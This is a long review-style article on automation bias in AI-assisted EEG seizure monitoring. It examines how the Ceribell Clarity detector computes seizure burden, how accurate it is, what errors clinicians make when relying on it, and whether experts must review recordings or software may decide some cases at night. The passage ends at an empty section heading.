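# Automation bias in AI-assisted seizure monitoring and the case for keeping expert judgement

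## Seizure monitoring, detection software and automation bias

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes, usually attached to the scalp. Hospitals use it to find seizures in patients who are too ill to show visible signs of them. Reading the recording takes specialist training, and specialists are hard to find at night, so some hospitals also run software that searches the signal for seizures and warns bedside staff. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output, such as one of these warnings, more than its reliability warrants. In seizure monitoring, it can lead a doctor to overlook a seizure or treat one that is not happening.

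### What an EEG shows

An EEG machine measures the difference in voltage between pairs of electrodes and draws each difference as a line over time. The voltages come from currents around nerve cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and reach the scalp only when at least 10 square centimetres of cortex are active in synchrony (Sharma, Nunes and Alkhachroum, 2022, *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures*). Smaller or deeper events may not appear on the recording. The same review describes 14 patients who had electrodes both inside the brain and on the scalp. The inner electrodes detected seizures in ten of them, but the scalp recording showed no seizure activity in six of those ten, so even a flawless reading of a scalp EEG can miss seizures.

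A seizure is a spell of abnormally excessive or synchronous activity among nerve cells. *Utility and rationale for continuous EEG monitoring* (Bitar, Khan and Rosenthal, 2024) gives the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's criteria for identifying one on an EEG. Either sharp discharges recur more than 2.5 times a second for at least 10 seconds, or a pattern lasting at least 10 seconds clearly evolves, meaning that its frequency, shape or location changes step by step in one direction. Electrographic status epilepticus, the emergency that most detection software targets, is seizure activity on the EEG that lasts at least 10 continuous minutes or fills at least 20% of an hour.

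Many recordings from very sick patients show patterns that are neither clearly seizures nor clearly something else, such as sharp waves that repeat once or twice a second without evolving. Neurologists call this grey zone the ictal–interictal continuum ("ictal" means belonging to a seizure). Bosque-Varela, Jannone-Pedro and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking the electrographical boundaries of status epilepticus* that it is unsettled whether such patterns harm the brain and which of them deserve treatment. Experts disagree with one another about these patterns, and many of the disputed alerts from detection software occur here.

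### Why seizures go unseen, and what delay costs

Most seizures in intensive care are nonconvulsive, meaning the patient does not shake. This is partly because a seizure's visible effects depend on where in the brain it occurs. A seizure in the area that controls movement makes a limb jerk, while one at the front of the frontal lobe may produce no outward sign. Bosque-Varela and colleagues add that coma, sedatives, mechanical ventilation and muscle-blocking drugs can hide whatever signs remain. *Continuous Versus Routine EEG in Critically Ill Patients Without Primary Neurologic Condition*, a 2026 analysis of a Swiss trial, points out that the seizures then look the same as encephalopathy, the general clouding of brain function that serious illness often brings. Nonconvulsive seizures can also be present after convulsions stop. Bitar and colleagues cite a figure of 48% for how many patients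 had nonconvulsive seizures on continuous EEG after their visible seizures had apparently responded to treatment.

Seizures become harder to stop the longer they last. Experimental work suggests that nerve cells gradually withdraw the receptors for benzodiazepines, the usual first drugs, from their surface. Fornari Caprara, Rissardo and colleagues (2026), in *Point-of-Care EEG for Non-Convulsive Seizure and Status Epilepticus*, give this as one reason to look for seizures early. There is also some clinical evidence. Misirocchi, Ballabeni and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency treatment delay and underdosing are associated with poor outcome*, followed 74 adults with nonconvulsive status epilepticus in an Italian hospital's emergency department. The median wait for an EEG was 221 minutes. Each further hour before antiseizure medication was associated with 11% higher odds of leaving hospital in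 a worse state than before the illness, after adjustment for severity, cause and prior disability. Delay was not independently associated with death, and an observational study of this size cannot establish that delay caused the worse outcomes.

Finding more seizures may not always help patients. A Swiss randomised trial in 364 patients compared 30 to 48 hours of continuous EEG with two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG detected more seizure activity, but Sharma and colleagues report similar mortality at six months. A false alarm that leads to treatment is itself harmful, because the drugs can depress breathing and lower blood pressure, and the strongest put the patient into an artificial coma.

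### From electrodes to treatment

Suppose an ambulance brings in a man of 70 who had a convulsion at home. The shaking has stopped, but he has not woken up. A conventional EEG needs a technologist to place 21 electrodes, and one may not be available at night or on a weekend. Sharma and colleagues describe a study at five American hospitals in which the median time to get a conventional EEG running was 239 minutes, compared with 5 minutes for a point-of-care system, which has few electrodes and which bedside staff can start.

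The best-documented system of this kind comes from the Californian company Ceribell. Kamousi, Karunakaran and colleagues (2020), several of whom were employees of the company, explain how it works in *Monitoring the Burden of Seizures and Highly Epileptiform Patterns in Critical Care*. A nurse fastens a headband with ten electrodes around the patient's head and connects it to a handheld recorder, which samples the signal 250 times a second and sends it over Wi-Fi to a remote server. There, a program called Clarity divides the signal into ten-second segments. For each segment, it measures the strength of the signal in different frequency bands, the shape and regularity of the waves, and how closely the channels resemble one another. It uses these features to classify the segment as seizure or non-seizure. Because there is no intermediate category, the program must count a borderline segment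 either entirely as seizure or entirely as non-seizure.

The program then calculates the seizure burden, the share of a time window that contains seizure activity. The window covers the last five minutes, or 30 segments, and moves forward every ten seconds. The software labels a burden of 10% (three segments) "frequent", 50% (15 segments) "abundant" and 90% (27 segments) "continuous". At 90% it also issues an alert for possible status epilepticus.

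If the man's brain begins to seize continuously at 2:10 and the program detects every segment, the burden passes 10% after half a minute and reaches 90% at 2:14:30, the earliest the alert can come. If the program misses four segments in every 30, the burden levels off at 87%, just under the threshold, and the alert never comes even though the seizure has not stopped.

The software can also miss status epilepticus made up of short, repeated seizures. A patient who seizes for one minute in every five spends 12 minutes of each hour in seizure, which is 20% and meets the definition of electrographic status epilepticus. The five-minute burden stays around 20% all night and never approaches 90%. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026) describes an additional monitor that newer versions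 of the software use to address this. It runs in parallel and turns positive after 10 minutes of continuous seizure activity or when seizures fill at least 20% of any hour.

Bedside staff see a burden trend, coloured from green (low) to red (high), and a notification when the burden crosses a threshold, but not the arithmetic behind them. The recorder also displays the raw trace, but few emergency nurses or doctors can interpret it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the current software in April 2025 to help qualified practitioners by marking stretches of recording that may contain seizures. The clearance warns that a notification can lag the start of a seizure by several minutes. It also states that the software gives no diagnostic conclusion and that its notifications cannot replace a trained expert watching the EEG in real time.

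That expert is usually somewhere else. A neurologist can open the man's trace through a web portal, but may do so within minutes or not until morning. In intensive care, where a continuous EEG may run for days, an expert reviews the recording at intervals, and between reviews the software may be the only thing monitoring the signal. These reviews are slow. In one study that Sharma and colleagues cite, reviewing 24 hours of raw trace took 38 minutes on average, and a compressed colour display cut that to 8 minutes.

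Automation bias is most likely to affect an emergency doctor's decisions between the software's alert and the expert's reading of the EEG. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From prehospital care to the emergency department*, advise clinicians to use seizure burden thresholds for triage and not as triggers for treatment. A burden above 90% justifies calling the neurologist at once and preparing stronger treatment. Between 10% and 90%, a first dose of a benzodiazepine may be reasonable on clinical grounds, but an anaesthetic coma should wait until someone has confirmed the seizure on the EEG. A patient who is visibly convulsing needs treatment immediately, whatever the software shows.

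### How to express a detector's accuracy

Four measures describe how often a detector is right, and therefore how much to rely on its alerts. Sensitivity is the share of seizures that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of non-seizures that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alerts per hour of recording.

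All four need a reference standard against which to score the detector. In this field, that is usually the majority opinion of a few experts who have read the same trace, so "correct" usually means "in agreement with most of the panel".

For the doctor at the bedside, the most important measure is positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. It can be low even when sensitivity and specificity are high. In the 353 recordings that Kamousi and colleagues analysed, the 90% alert detected all nine cases of status epilepticus and had a specificity of 93%. It also fired in 24 recordings without status epilepticus, so only 9 of 33 alerts, or 27%, were correct. Because the condition is rare, even a small percentage of false alerts among the many recordings without it can outnumber the true cases. The same alert produced 0.06 false detections an hour, which is about one every 17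 hours for a single patient, or one every 100 minutes on a unit that monitors ten patients at once.

### Automation bias

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied pilots in simulated cockpits and found that they sometimes acted on false automated warnings and sometimes missed faults that the automation had not reported, even though other instruments showed the aircraft's true state. Medical researchers took up the idea as computers began to flag drug interactions and suspicious scans. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) builds on two reviews of such computer aids (Goddard et al., 2012; Lyell and Coiera, 2017) and extends them to 35 newer studies of people working with artificial intelligence.

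Those earlier reviews found that reliance grows with workload, time pressure and the difficulty of checking the output. The last factor matters a lot in seizure monitoring. A doctor can check a drug-interaction warning against a reference book in a minute, but checking a seizure alert requires reading an EEG, and the hospital installed the software because it lacked people with that skill. Accuracy can add to the problem, because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

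Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on an automated output that is wrong. In the case of the man from the ambulance, the software might wrongly classify sharp waves that repeat once a second as seizure activity and issue its 90% alert. A doctor who puts him into an anaesthetic coma because of that alert, without looking at the trace or waiting for the neurologist, has made a commission error and exposed him unnecessarily to the risks of a ventilator.

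An omission error is failing to notice or act because the software gave no warning. *Gaining Clarity on the Claritɣ Algorithm* (Parvizi, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023), a letter from some of the program's developers, shows a recording that could lead to one. The patient, from a group of cardiac-arrest survivors whom other doctors had studied, had fragmented seizures, but an early version of the software displayed a seizure burden of 0% throughout, as a flat green line. The developers stress that the alarm exists to announce a high burden and was never meant to catch brief seizures. If a nurse sees the patient's eyelid twitch rhythmically but calls no one because the line is green, the omission error is the nurse's failure to call, not the software's miss.

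### Neighbouring errors

Automation complacency is the concept most closely related to automation bias. AHRQ, the US federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, defines it as the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when they are highly reliable. Complacency is a problem of attention, in which the doctor stops opening the trace, while automation bias in the narrower sense affects the decision of a doctor who opens the trace, has doubts and follows the alert anyway. Researchers dispute how distinct the two are. Romeo and Conti treat them as interchangeable for simplicity, which is hard to fault for omission errors, since the notes show no entry whether a nurse never looked or looked and deferred to the green line. The difference matters more for remedies, because requiring someone to open the trace every two hours may help against inattention but do little for a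 reader who defers.

Anchoring is the tendency to be swayed by the first information received, whether or not it came from a machine. For example, a doctor may read every ambiguous wave as a seizure because the ambulance crew handed the patient over as "status epilepticus", with no automation involved. An alert can also act as an anchor, in which case anchoring and automation bias overlap. To tell them apart, a study would have to give the same wrong suggestion to two groups of readers, presenting it to one as coming from software and to the other as coming from a colleague.

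Alarm fatigue has the opposite effect to automation bias and leads staff to rely too little on the software. Staff who have answered many false alarms begin to respond slowly or not at all, even when an alarm is correct. Luo and colleagues note that lower alert thresholds raise this risk because they produce more false positives. A unit can have both problems at once, for example when nurses silence the alarms and a night doctor takes every remaining green display as proof that nothing is wrong.

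Trusting a system for good reason is different from all of these. In Romeo and Conti's terms, people calibrate their trust well when they rely on automation where it provides accurate information and hold back where it does not. A doctor who moves a patient down the list for expert review after a long run of green displays may be doing this, provided the software has proved good at ruling out seizures in similar patients.

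### When a reliable detector is wrong

The definition is hardest to apply when a clinician follows a detector that is usually right but is wrong this time. In the earlier example of the man with the red display, the doctor checks that the electrodes have good contact, sees sharp repetitive waves on the trace, notes that the man has not woken since his convulsion, gives one dose of a benzodiazepine and calls the neurologist. Forty minutes later, the neurologist reads the pattern as periodic discharges that do not amount to a seizure.

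The doctor made a commission error as defined above, because the detector's output was wrong and the doctor acted on it. But this does not show that the doctor was biased. Automation bias means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants, and the doctor relied on the detector only modestly, giving one dose of a drug that the clinical picture already made reasonable, with confirmation on the way. Someone who knew the detector's exact record might have done the same.

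In a variation of this case, the alert is identical, but the neurologist is on the telephone and says that the trace shows muscle artefact from shivering. The doctor starts an anaesthetic infusion anyway because the display is red. The output is no more wrong than before, but this is automation bias on any definition because the doctor has set aside better evidence that was readily available.

In many real cases, "usually reliable" is too vague to show whether a clinician trusted an alert too much. In the recordings that Kamousi and colleagues analysed, the 90% alert missed no patient with status epilepticus, so a doctor might fairly call it reliable. Yet nearly three in four alerts came from patients whom the experts did not judge to be in status epilepticus. Most of those patients did have abnormal, seizure-like patterns, and 30 of the 33 alerts marked either status epilepticus or something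 close to it. This record justifies fetching an expert at once, but not inducing an anaesthetic coma. Trust in the same alert can therefore be well founded for one action and excessive for another. A claim of automation bias has to specify the action as well as the output, and take account of what the clinician could have checked and how much harm waiting for the check would have done.

Romeo and Conti instead describe commission errors as inappropriate actions that people take on wrong automated advice without verifying it against other sources. By that definition, a doctor who acts on wrong advice without looking at the trace is at fault even if looking would have changed nothing. This standard is easier to apply because an observer can see whether someone checked, whereas they would have to estimate whether reliance was warranted. But a nurse in a small hospital would also be at fault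 for following the protocol, even if they cannot read an EEG and have nobody to ask.

A bad outcome is even weaker evidence of automation bias. Patients with status epilepticus often die of the stroke or infection that caused it, whatever the staff do, and a doctor without any software might have misjudged the same patient in the same way. Experts can also disagree about whether the software was wrong. Alsherbini and colleagues had experts read 604 recordings, then grouped the experts into every possible panel of three. The number of patients judged to have status epilepticus ranged from 4 to 18, depending on the panel.

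Researchers need a comparison to show automation bias. They can give similar clinicians the same recordings with correct advice, wrong advice or no advice, then measure how much more often clinicians make the error suggested by the wrong advice than they do without advice. In a hypothetical example, if readers miss 20% of seizures unaided and 35% when the software fails to flag them, the software's failure accounts for the extra 15 percentage points, and the other 20 are ordinary human error. A good outcome does not show that an individual doctor is free of this bias. A doctor who accepts every alert without looking at the recording will be right whenever the software is right, and the patient's notes will not show whether the doctor looked.

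## The case that experts must decide and software only assist

The developers of the best-documented seizure detector and the neurologists who have criticised it agree that the software should inform a clinician's decision and not take its place. The reasoning behind that position rests on four claims:

1. Detectors make errors that change what happens to patients.
2. A decision to treat takes clinical information that the detector does not have.
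3. Clinicians tend to defer to automated output, so the detector's errors pass into care.
4. An expert who reads the raw trace catches many of those errors.

If these claims hold, software output alone should not determine whether a patient receives treatment. Some advocates go further and want an expert to read every recording, whatever the software shows. The claims support the first position better than the second, and each claim faces a serious objection.

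### Seizures behind a reading of 0%

The best-known failure of a detector in use comes from Kent Hospital in Warwick, Rhode Island. In *Automated Seizure Detection in Patients with Cardiac Arrest*, Villamar, Ayub and Koenig (2023) reviewed the recordings of 21 intensive care patients monitored with Ceribell's point-of-care system between June 2021 and March 2022. Patients who stay comatose after their heart restarts often have seizures, and guidelines recommend an urgent EEG for them. Epileptologists (neurologists who specialise in epilepsy) read the raw traces and found repeated seizures in four patients, two of whom were in electrographic status epilepticus within the first 24 hours. Clarity, the detection program, displayed a seizure burden of 0% throughout all four recordings. Villamar and his colleagues concluded that a qualified reader must review every raw recording promptly, whatever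 burden the software displays.

Four patients are too few to establish a miss rate, since a detector that caught half of such patients would still miss all four about one time in 16. The study also used an early version of the program, version 4.0 according to the review *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care*, so it does not measure the software's present accuracy.

Some of the program's developers replied in the letter that gave the earlier example of a flat green line. Parvizi and colleagues agreed that artificial intelligence was not ready to replace neurologists and wrote that they had never designed Clarity to replace trained clinicians. They had aimed the alarm at a high seizure burden because they believed only a high burden injures the brain, citing a 1973 experiment on baboons. They also warned against extrapolating from cardiac-arrest survivors, whose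 recordings contain a lot of shivering and equipment noise and whose seizures can be so faint that neurologists also find them hard to identify. Version 6.0, released in November 2022, did better on two of the cases.

The 90% alarm threshold explains why no alarm sounded for brief or scattered seizures, but it does not explain a reading of 0%. A single ten-second segment classified as seizure would have raised the burden to about 3%. Status epilepticus fills at least 60 such segments, and in the two patients who had it, the program classified none of them as seizure. It failed to identify the waveform, which it must do before the threshold matters. If either patient seized for ten minutes without a break, the burden should have reached 100%, so the program also failed at the task its developers describe.

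The improvement on two cases is also weak evidence. The company retrains the program about twice a year, partly on cases that users report as missed. The new version's better results on these two recordings are less impressive if it was trained on them, and the letter does not state whether it was.

An argument based on Kent Hospital must also account for later versions of the software. Ceribell (2025) reported that, with version 7, none of 21 recordings with status epilepticus showed a burden of 0%, but 3 of 28 with lesser seizures did. *One-year Summary of Real-world Feedback Cases* (Alsherbini, Puranik and colleagues, 2024) describes a company-funded programme through which clinicians could dispute the software's output. In the year to April 2024, they submitted 233 of more than 50,000 recordings. Expert reviewers judged that the software had missed status epilepticus in 7 and other seizures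 in 14, and had wrongly signalled status epilepticus in 71. When the company ran a later version on the same recordings, these figures fell to 3, 6 and 29, but the company had used 25 of the recordings for training.

These counts confirm that serious errors occur and suggest that upgrades reduce them. They cannot show that errors are rare, because the programme learns of a missed seizure only if someone reads the trace, notices that it disagrees with the display and reports it. If staff trusted a green display and nobody read the trace, the missed seizure was not recorded.

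### Rare patterns and human labels

In *The indispensable human factor in EEG-based artificial intelligence*, a letter to *Epilepsia*, Nascimento and Westover (2026) give a reason to expect some errors to persist. They accept that several models now match or surpass experts on selected parts of EEG interpretation, but they worry about "corner cases". These include abnormalities that call for action but look atypical, such as a seizure that has an unusual shape, evolves in an uncommon way or is partly buried in interference. Corner cases also include interference that imitates a seizure. An experienced reader can interpret such a trace using knowledge of how the brain produces its signals, whereas a model learns from examples, and its training data contain few rare ones.

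More data would help, but little is available. Large language models train on billions of examples, which can dilute the effect of bad labels. EEG models typically train on tens of thousands of recordings or fewer, partly because hospitals keep most of the world's EEG data in closed archives. Human readers supply virtually all the labels, and a model trained on inconsistent labels performs worse. Long-term video recordings and patient outcomes would give a firmer standard, but they exist only for some patients, so expert consensus usually has to be the standard instead.

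In the letter, Nascimento and Westover also estimate that current tools handle no more than a handful of the 68 findings listed in an earlier project as ones every trainee neurologist should know. The standard terminology for critical care yields more than 100 pattern combinations, and most of them have no large labelled dataset. In 2026, Alsherbini and colleagues studied 604 recordings, of which 26 had findings outside the main categories. The most common was burst suppression, in which bursts of activity alternate with near silence. A program that only sorts segments into seizure and non-seizure cannot report burst suppression, so it can correctly indicate no seizure while the brain is gravely abnormal.

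Only some of these arguments apply to reading an individual patient's EEG. Even if experts must label the training data and validate the models, it does not follow that an expert must read each patient's recording. A hospital laboratory needs chemists to calibrate its analysers, but no chemist confirms every potassium result. The points about rare patterns and missing findings do apply to individual patients, but less strongly when the only question is whether the patient is in status epilepticus now. Nascimento and Westover write that specialists alone will never meet the world's demand for EEG reading, and they call for partnership between readers and software. Their letter is unlikely to reflect opposition to the technology, since Westover co-founded and holds equity in Beacon Biosignals, a company that applies machine learning to EEG.

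### What the detector does not know

Clarity receives only the electrical signal, so it has no information about the sedative a nurse gave ten minutes ago, the old stroke on the scan or what the patient is doing. In *Utility of Rapid-Response EEG's Seizure Detection Algorithm*, Sheikh, Haynes and colleagues (2025) reviewed 83 recordings from a Virginia community hospital with no neurologists on site. Rapid blinking and chewing caused some of the false detections. Anyone at the bedside could have seen that at least 39 of the patients were awake and in their usual mental state.

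Experts who have only the trace face the same difficulty. Alsherbini and colleagues asked their reviewers whether they would recommend antiseizure medication in each case, and many hesitated without the patient's history or a list of drugs already given. The claim about context is therefore an argument for combining the trace with information from the bedside. A remote neurologist who reads the recording without the notes, or without speaking to the doctor who examined the patient, has only part of the information needed to decide on treatment.

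A suggestive clinical history can also mislead experts by making them more likely to call an EEG abnormal. In *"History Bias" in the Interpretation of EEG by Experts* (Yuan, Sheikh and colleagues, 2025), 12 experts read the same 25 outpatient EEGs twice, at least 60 days apart, without being told that the recordings were the same. The first time they saw only the patient's age and sex, and the second time they also read a short clinical history. For the 14 patients whose history suggested epilepsy, 18% of responses changed from normal to abnormal and 5% changed the other way.

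Some of those changes may have been corrections, since knowing a patient's history can help a reader notice something real. Even if all of them were mistakes, they were mistakes in describing a trace, which is a separate step from choosing treatment. Nobody could sensibly choose a dose of sedative without knowing what the patient had already received. Yuan and colleagues recommend describing the EEG in full before looking at the clinical data, so the reader still gets the context, but later.

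Software could be given this information too. Kerr, McFarlane and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the impact of a computer-aided diagnostic score on the clinical diagnosis*, tested a program that uses the patient's history to distinguish epileptic seizures from functional ones, which look similar but have a different cause. A detector that combined such information with the EEG would weaken the claim about context. That claim is true of Clarity because of the inputs its developers chose, and it might not be true of a successor.

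### Do clinicians defer?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though the strength of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable. In one experiment, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software suggested it and 40% of the time when the software was wrong. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, an ethics paper from 2021, describes automation bias as common in medical decisions and argues that measures can reduce it but not reliably remove it.

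However, clinicians often ignore correct suggestions from software. In the study by Kerr and colleagues, readers who began with the wrong diagnosis accepted a correct suggestion in only 30–45% of cases, and the researchers found that no reader adopted the program's errors uncritically. *Clinical application of artificial intelligence technology in epilepsy*, a 2026 review, attributes both over-reliance and complete distrust to a lack of training in how these tools work.

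Kerr's readers, however, worked through written cases online and had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the program's suggestion, so they had an opinion of their own to defend. A night doctor who cannot read an EEG has only a view of the patient and a coloured display, with no initial opinion about the trace, and may have much less to set against a wrong alert. The risk of deference therefore depends on who is using the software and what else they can check. The case for expert judgement does not depend on all clinicians being equally prone to it.

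### What an expert's reading adds

At Kent Hospital, epileptologists saw seizures where the program displayed none. This directly supports the claim that experts catch the program's errors, but the result is partly a product of the method, because the experts' opinion was also the reference standard.

Comparing experts with one another removes some of that advantage. Alsherbini and colleagues scored seven experts against the group's majority opinion, which had identified eight cases of status epilepticus. The experts' sensitivity ranged from 12.5% (one of the eight cases) to 100%. A second look by the least sensitive expert would have done little to protect a patient from a miss.

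However, the experts typically had higher specificity than the software, meaning fewer false alarms, when the researchers compared each expert with the majority of the others. When the researchers simulated having experts judge only the recordings that the software had flagged, the experts' sensitivity stayed the same and their specificity improved. The study had only eight cases, no clinical information and several authors employed by the manufacturer, so these results are not conclusive. But they suggest that an expert is a better safeguard against treating a nonexistent seizure than against missing a real one. The argument is therefore stronger for consulting an expert before an anaesthetic coma than for having an expert reread every green recording.

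Experts must also read the trace in time to guide treatment. Parvizi and colleagues point out that even well-resourced hospitals with neurologists on call have gaps, especially after hours. An expert who reads the trace at eight in the morning may correct the diagnosis, but by then the patient may have had six hours of unnecessary sedation or untreated seizures.

### When the human check is only nominal

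Anyone who argues that clinicians defer to software, but relies on a clinician to catch its mistakes, has to explain why that clinician won't defer too. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can erode the human ability it depends on. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) applies this idea to medicine. It predicts from earlier research on automation bias, without measuring it, that a clinician will not recover a finding the program omits. Trials with flawed software are consistent with this prediction. In one, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the researchers suggested that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe.

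A little arithmetic shows how quickly the protection disappears. Let *m* be the share of seizures that the software misses, *c* the share of those that a reader would catch by examining the trace, and *d* the share of recordings in which the reader simply accepts the display. The share of seizures that both miss is then

*m* × (1 − *c* × (1 − *d*)).

Suppose the software misses 100 of every 1,000 seizures, and a reader who checks the recording would catch 80% of those 100. If the reader always checks, 20 seizures go unnoticed. If the reader accepts the software's output without checking half the time, 60 go unnoticed, and if the reader never checks, all 100 do. These figures are invented, and 80% may be too high, because the seizures that software misses are often hard for people to detect too.

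The reader's skill may also decline. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses software that classifies bone marrow cells. Hospitals want it because specialists are scarce and short of time, but specialists who hand over the routine work may lose the skill they need to recognise the software's mistakes. In the formula, *c* falls while *d* rises. Gitau argues this without data on how fast such deskilling happens. Nascimento and Westover share the concern to the extent that they want human readers to keep training new readers as automation spreads.

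The two claims can be reconciled if they are about different people. An emergency doctor who cannot read an EEG is likely to defer to the software, while a neurologist catches the error. But expertise alone does not make a reading independent. In the figure that accompanies the developers' letter, the coloured burden trend sits directly beneath the trace, so a neurologist may notice the green line before studying the waves.

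The argument therefore supports an independent reading, in which the expert judges the trace before seeing the software's output. Villamar and his co-authors come close to this when they call for review of the raw recording regardless of the displayed burden. Simply having a human in the process is a much weaker safeguard. Dropping the check altogether, as a critic might propose because it adds little and takes hours, would be justified only where hospitals had let it become a formality and could not repair it.

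### Support by label and support in use

Software that its maker or a regulator describes as an aid to a clinician may not be one in practice. It is an aid only if the clinician really could have decided otherwise, because someone looked at other evidence in time and had the authority to overrule the output. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the general point that a person can keep formal responsibility for a decision while the system redirects their attention and confidence.

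Labels for seizure software vary. In 2023 the FDA cleared Ceribell's status epilepticus monitor for diagnosing electrographic status epilepticus in adults, but its 2025 clearance, as noted earlier, says the software does not provide any diagnostic conclusion. A doctor looking at a red display overnight is unlikely to know which wording applies.

Hospital protocols are a better guide to how the software works in practice. *AI-Based Detection of Seizure and Nonconvulsive Status Epilepticus in a Community Hospital* (Shivamurthy, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol under which doctors treat a patient and call for neurology review if the seizure burden reaches 90% and clinical suspicion is high. In all other cases, a neurologist reads the EEG urgently or routinely. Over three months in 2023, the hospital monitored 166 patients, one of whom had nonconvulsive status epilepticus.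 The software detected it, and intravenous treatment began within 30 minutes of the burden passing 90%. Five other recordings reached 90% without confirmed status epilepticus.

This protocol satisfies the modest conclusion, since the display alone never triggers treatment, but not the ambitious one, because a patient can receive a first dose before any expert has seen the trace. Ceribell funded the study, and a single true case is weak evidence about outcomes, but the protocol gives the bedside doctor a real part in the decision. The Virginia hospital used software from the same company with less specialist help, and Sheikh and colleagues name the lack of neurologist supervision as a limitation that probably affects the software's reliability there.

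"Support" can mean quite different arrangements. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, recommend that automated EEG serve as a second reader, a triage tool or a quantitative assistant. An expert still examines every recording when the software is a second reader, but a triage tool influences which recordings an expert sees first, so one wrongly marked green may wait until morning.

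Software has the most influence when hospitals use it to rule seizures out. Ceribell's *Clinical Data and Supporting Evidence* gives the program's goal as alerting to status epilepticus or ruling it out. In *Accuracy of Seizure Burden Monitoring and Detection of Status Epilepticus*, Parvizi, Gupta and colleagues recommend version 8 for "immediate rule out" after it detected 24 of 25 cases and displayed a seizure burden of 10% in the one it missed. A red display prompts someone to act, and that person may question it. After a green display, the doctor may withhold treatment and call nobody, and no later step requires anyone to look at the EEG trace. A hospital that works this way leaves the decision not to treat to the software, even if the label describes it as an aid.

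## The case for letting software decide some cases

Expert review protects a patient only if the expert reads the trace before somebody has to act. When no expert can, the doctor at the bedside must still decide whether to treat or wait. People who would let software decide some of these cases therefore compare it with the care the patient would otherwise get, which at night may be an examination and a guess. A detector with obvious faults can still be better than that.

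### Who is there to read the trace

The shortage is worst in poor countries. Ryvlin, Beniczky and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Improving the Management of People With Epilepsy*, put the average for sub-Saharan Africa at 0.6 neurologists per million people, and ten African countries have none. Rich countries have different gaps. The University Hospital in Erlangen, Germany, which serves about a million people, has neurologists in its emergency room day and night, but its technicians record routine EEGs only from 8am to 4pm on working days, according to *Evaluation of simplified wireless EEG recordings in the neurological emergency room*.

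The neurologist on duty is not always an expert at reading EEGs. *Education Research*, a review of EEG teaching, notes that neurologists without fellowship training in EEG or epilepsy interpret most recordings. According to *Curriculum Innovation*, American neurology trainees typically spend less than two months on EEG, and only about 60% of those in their final year feel confident reading one.

Patients wait first for the electrodes to be placed and then for the recording to be read. Headbands have greatly shortened the first wait. Luo and colleagues cite a nurse-led programme in a community hospital that cut the median time to EEG from 562 minutes to 74. Headbands don't shorten the wait for a reader, which can be much longer. In one series of 286 emergency EEGs, the formal report came an average of 1.13 days after the request. Ward and colleagues (2023) cite that figure in *Implementation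 and impact of a point of care electroencephalography platform* to explain why smaller hospitals need something faster.

Either software or a distant expert can fill this second gap. *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care* describes a network in which epileptologists at academic centres read headband recordings from community hospitals through a web portal. Transfers to larger hospitals fell from 44.6% of patients before the headbands arrived to 5% when local neurologists read the recordings, and to none once the remote epileptologists took over. A hospital that could join such a network doesn't have to choose between software and a guess. The case for letting software decide is strongest where no such network exists or when its readers are asleep.

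### How good is a bedside guess?

The DECIDE study, published in 2020 and funded by Ceribell, tested whether a brief EEG from a headband helped doctors recognise seizures. Doctors at five American hospitals recorded whether they suspected seizures in 181 intensive care patients. They then fitted the headband, listened to the EEG converted into sound for 30 seconds from each side of the head, watched the trace for a minute, and answered again. Compared with three experts' later judgement of the same stretch of recording, the doctors' sensitivity rose from 77.8% to 100% and their specificity from 63.9% to 89%. They changed their minds about seizures in 40% of patients and about treatment in 20%.

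Only nine patients were having a seizure during the check, so the gain in sensitivity rests on two people. The specificity figures are more reliable, and they are unfavourable to unaided judgement. The doctors had suspected a seizure in 56 of the 155 patients who were not having one. In all, 7 of their 63 suspicions were right (11%), compared with 9 of 26 (35%) after the brief look at the EEG.

Clarity's 90% alert was correct 27% of the time in the recordings that Kamousi and colleagues analysed. That looks poor compared with an expert, but respectable compared with the 11% that these doctors, most of whom had training in neurology, managed unaided. The comparison is rough, because the patients differed and the alert was meant to detect status epilepticus, which is rarer than seizures in general. Still, it is probably the best single argument for giving software more authority at night.

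The doctors in DECIDE, though, heard and saw the signal without automated detection, so the study did not test software. Their treatment answers were also hypothetical. *Comparing Seizures Captured by Rapid Response EEG and Conventional EEG Recordings* explains that the hospitals based actual treatment on clinical suspicion or the later conventional EEG. The study is good evidence for getting an EEG quickly. It also suggests that doctors with very little EEG experience can do much better with two minutes of signal, which supports helping doctors as much as it supports replacing them.

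Newer studies include the software. Among 157 emergency patients monitored with Clarity, whose recordings a neurologist then reviewed, doctors changed antiseizure treatment after the EEG in 59%. They escalated it in 52% of patients with seizures or seizure-like patterns and in 25% of the others. Luo and colleagues also report a pooled analysis of four cohorts, with 298 patients, in which point-of-care EEG was associated with 26 fewer patients per 100 receiving unnecessary antiseizure drugs. The cohorts varied widely, and nobody can separate the effect of earlier EEG from that of the algorithm. No completed randomised trial has shown that rapid EEG, with or without software, improves survival or recovery.

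### Three things a hospital could delegate

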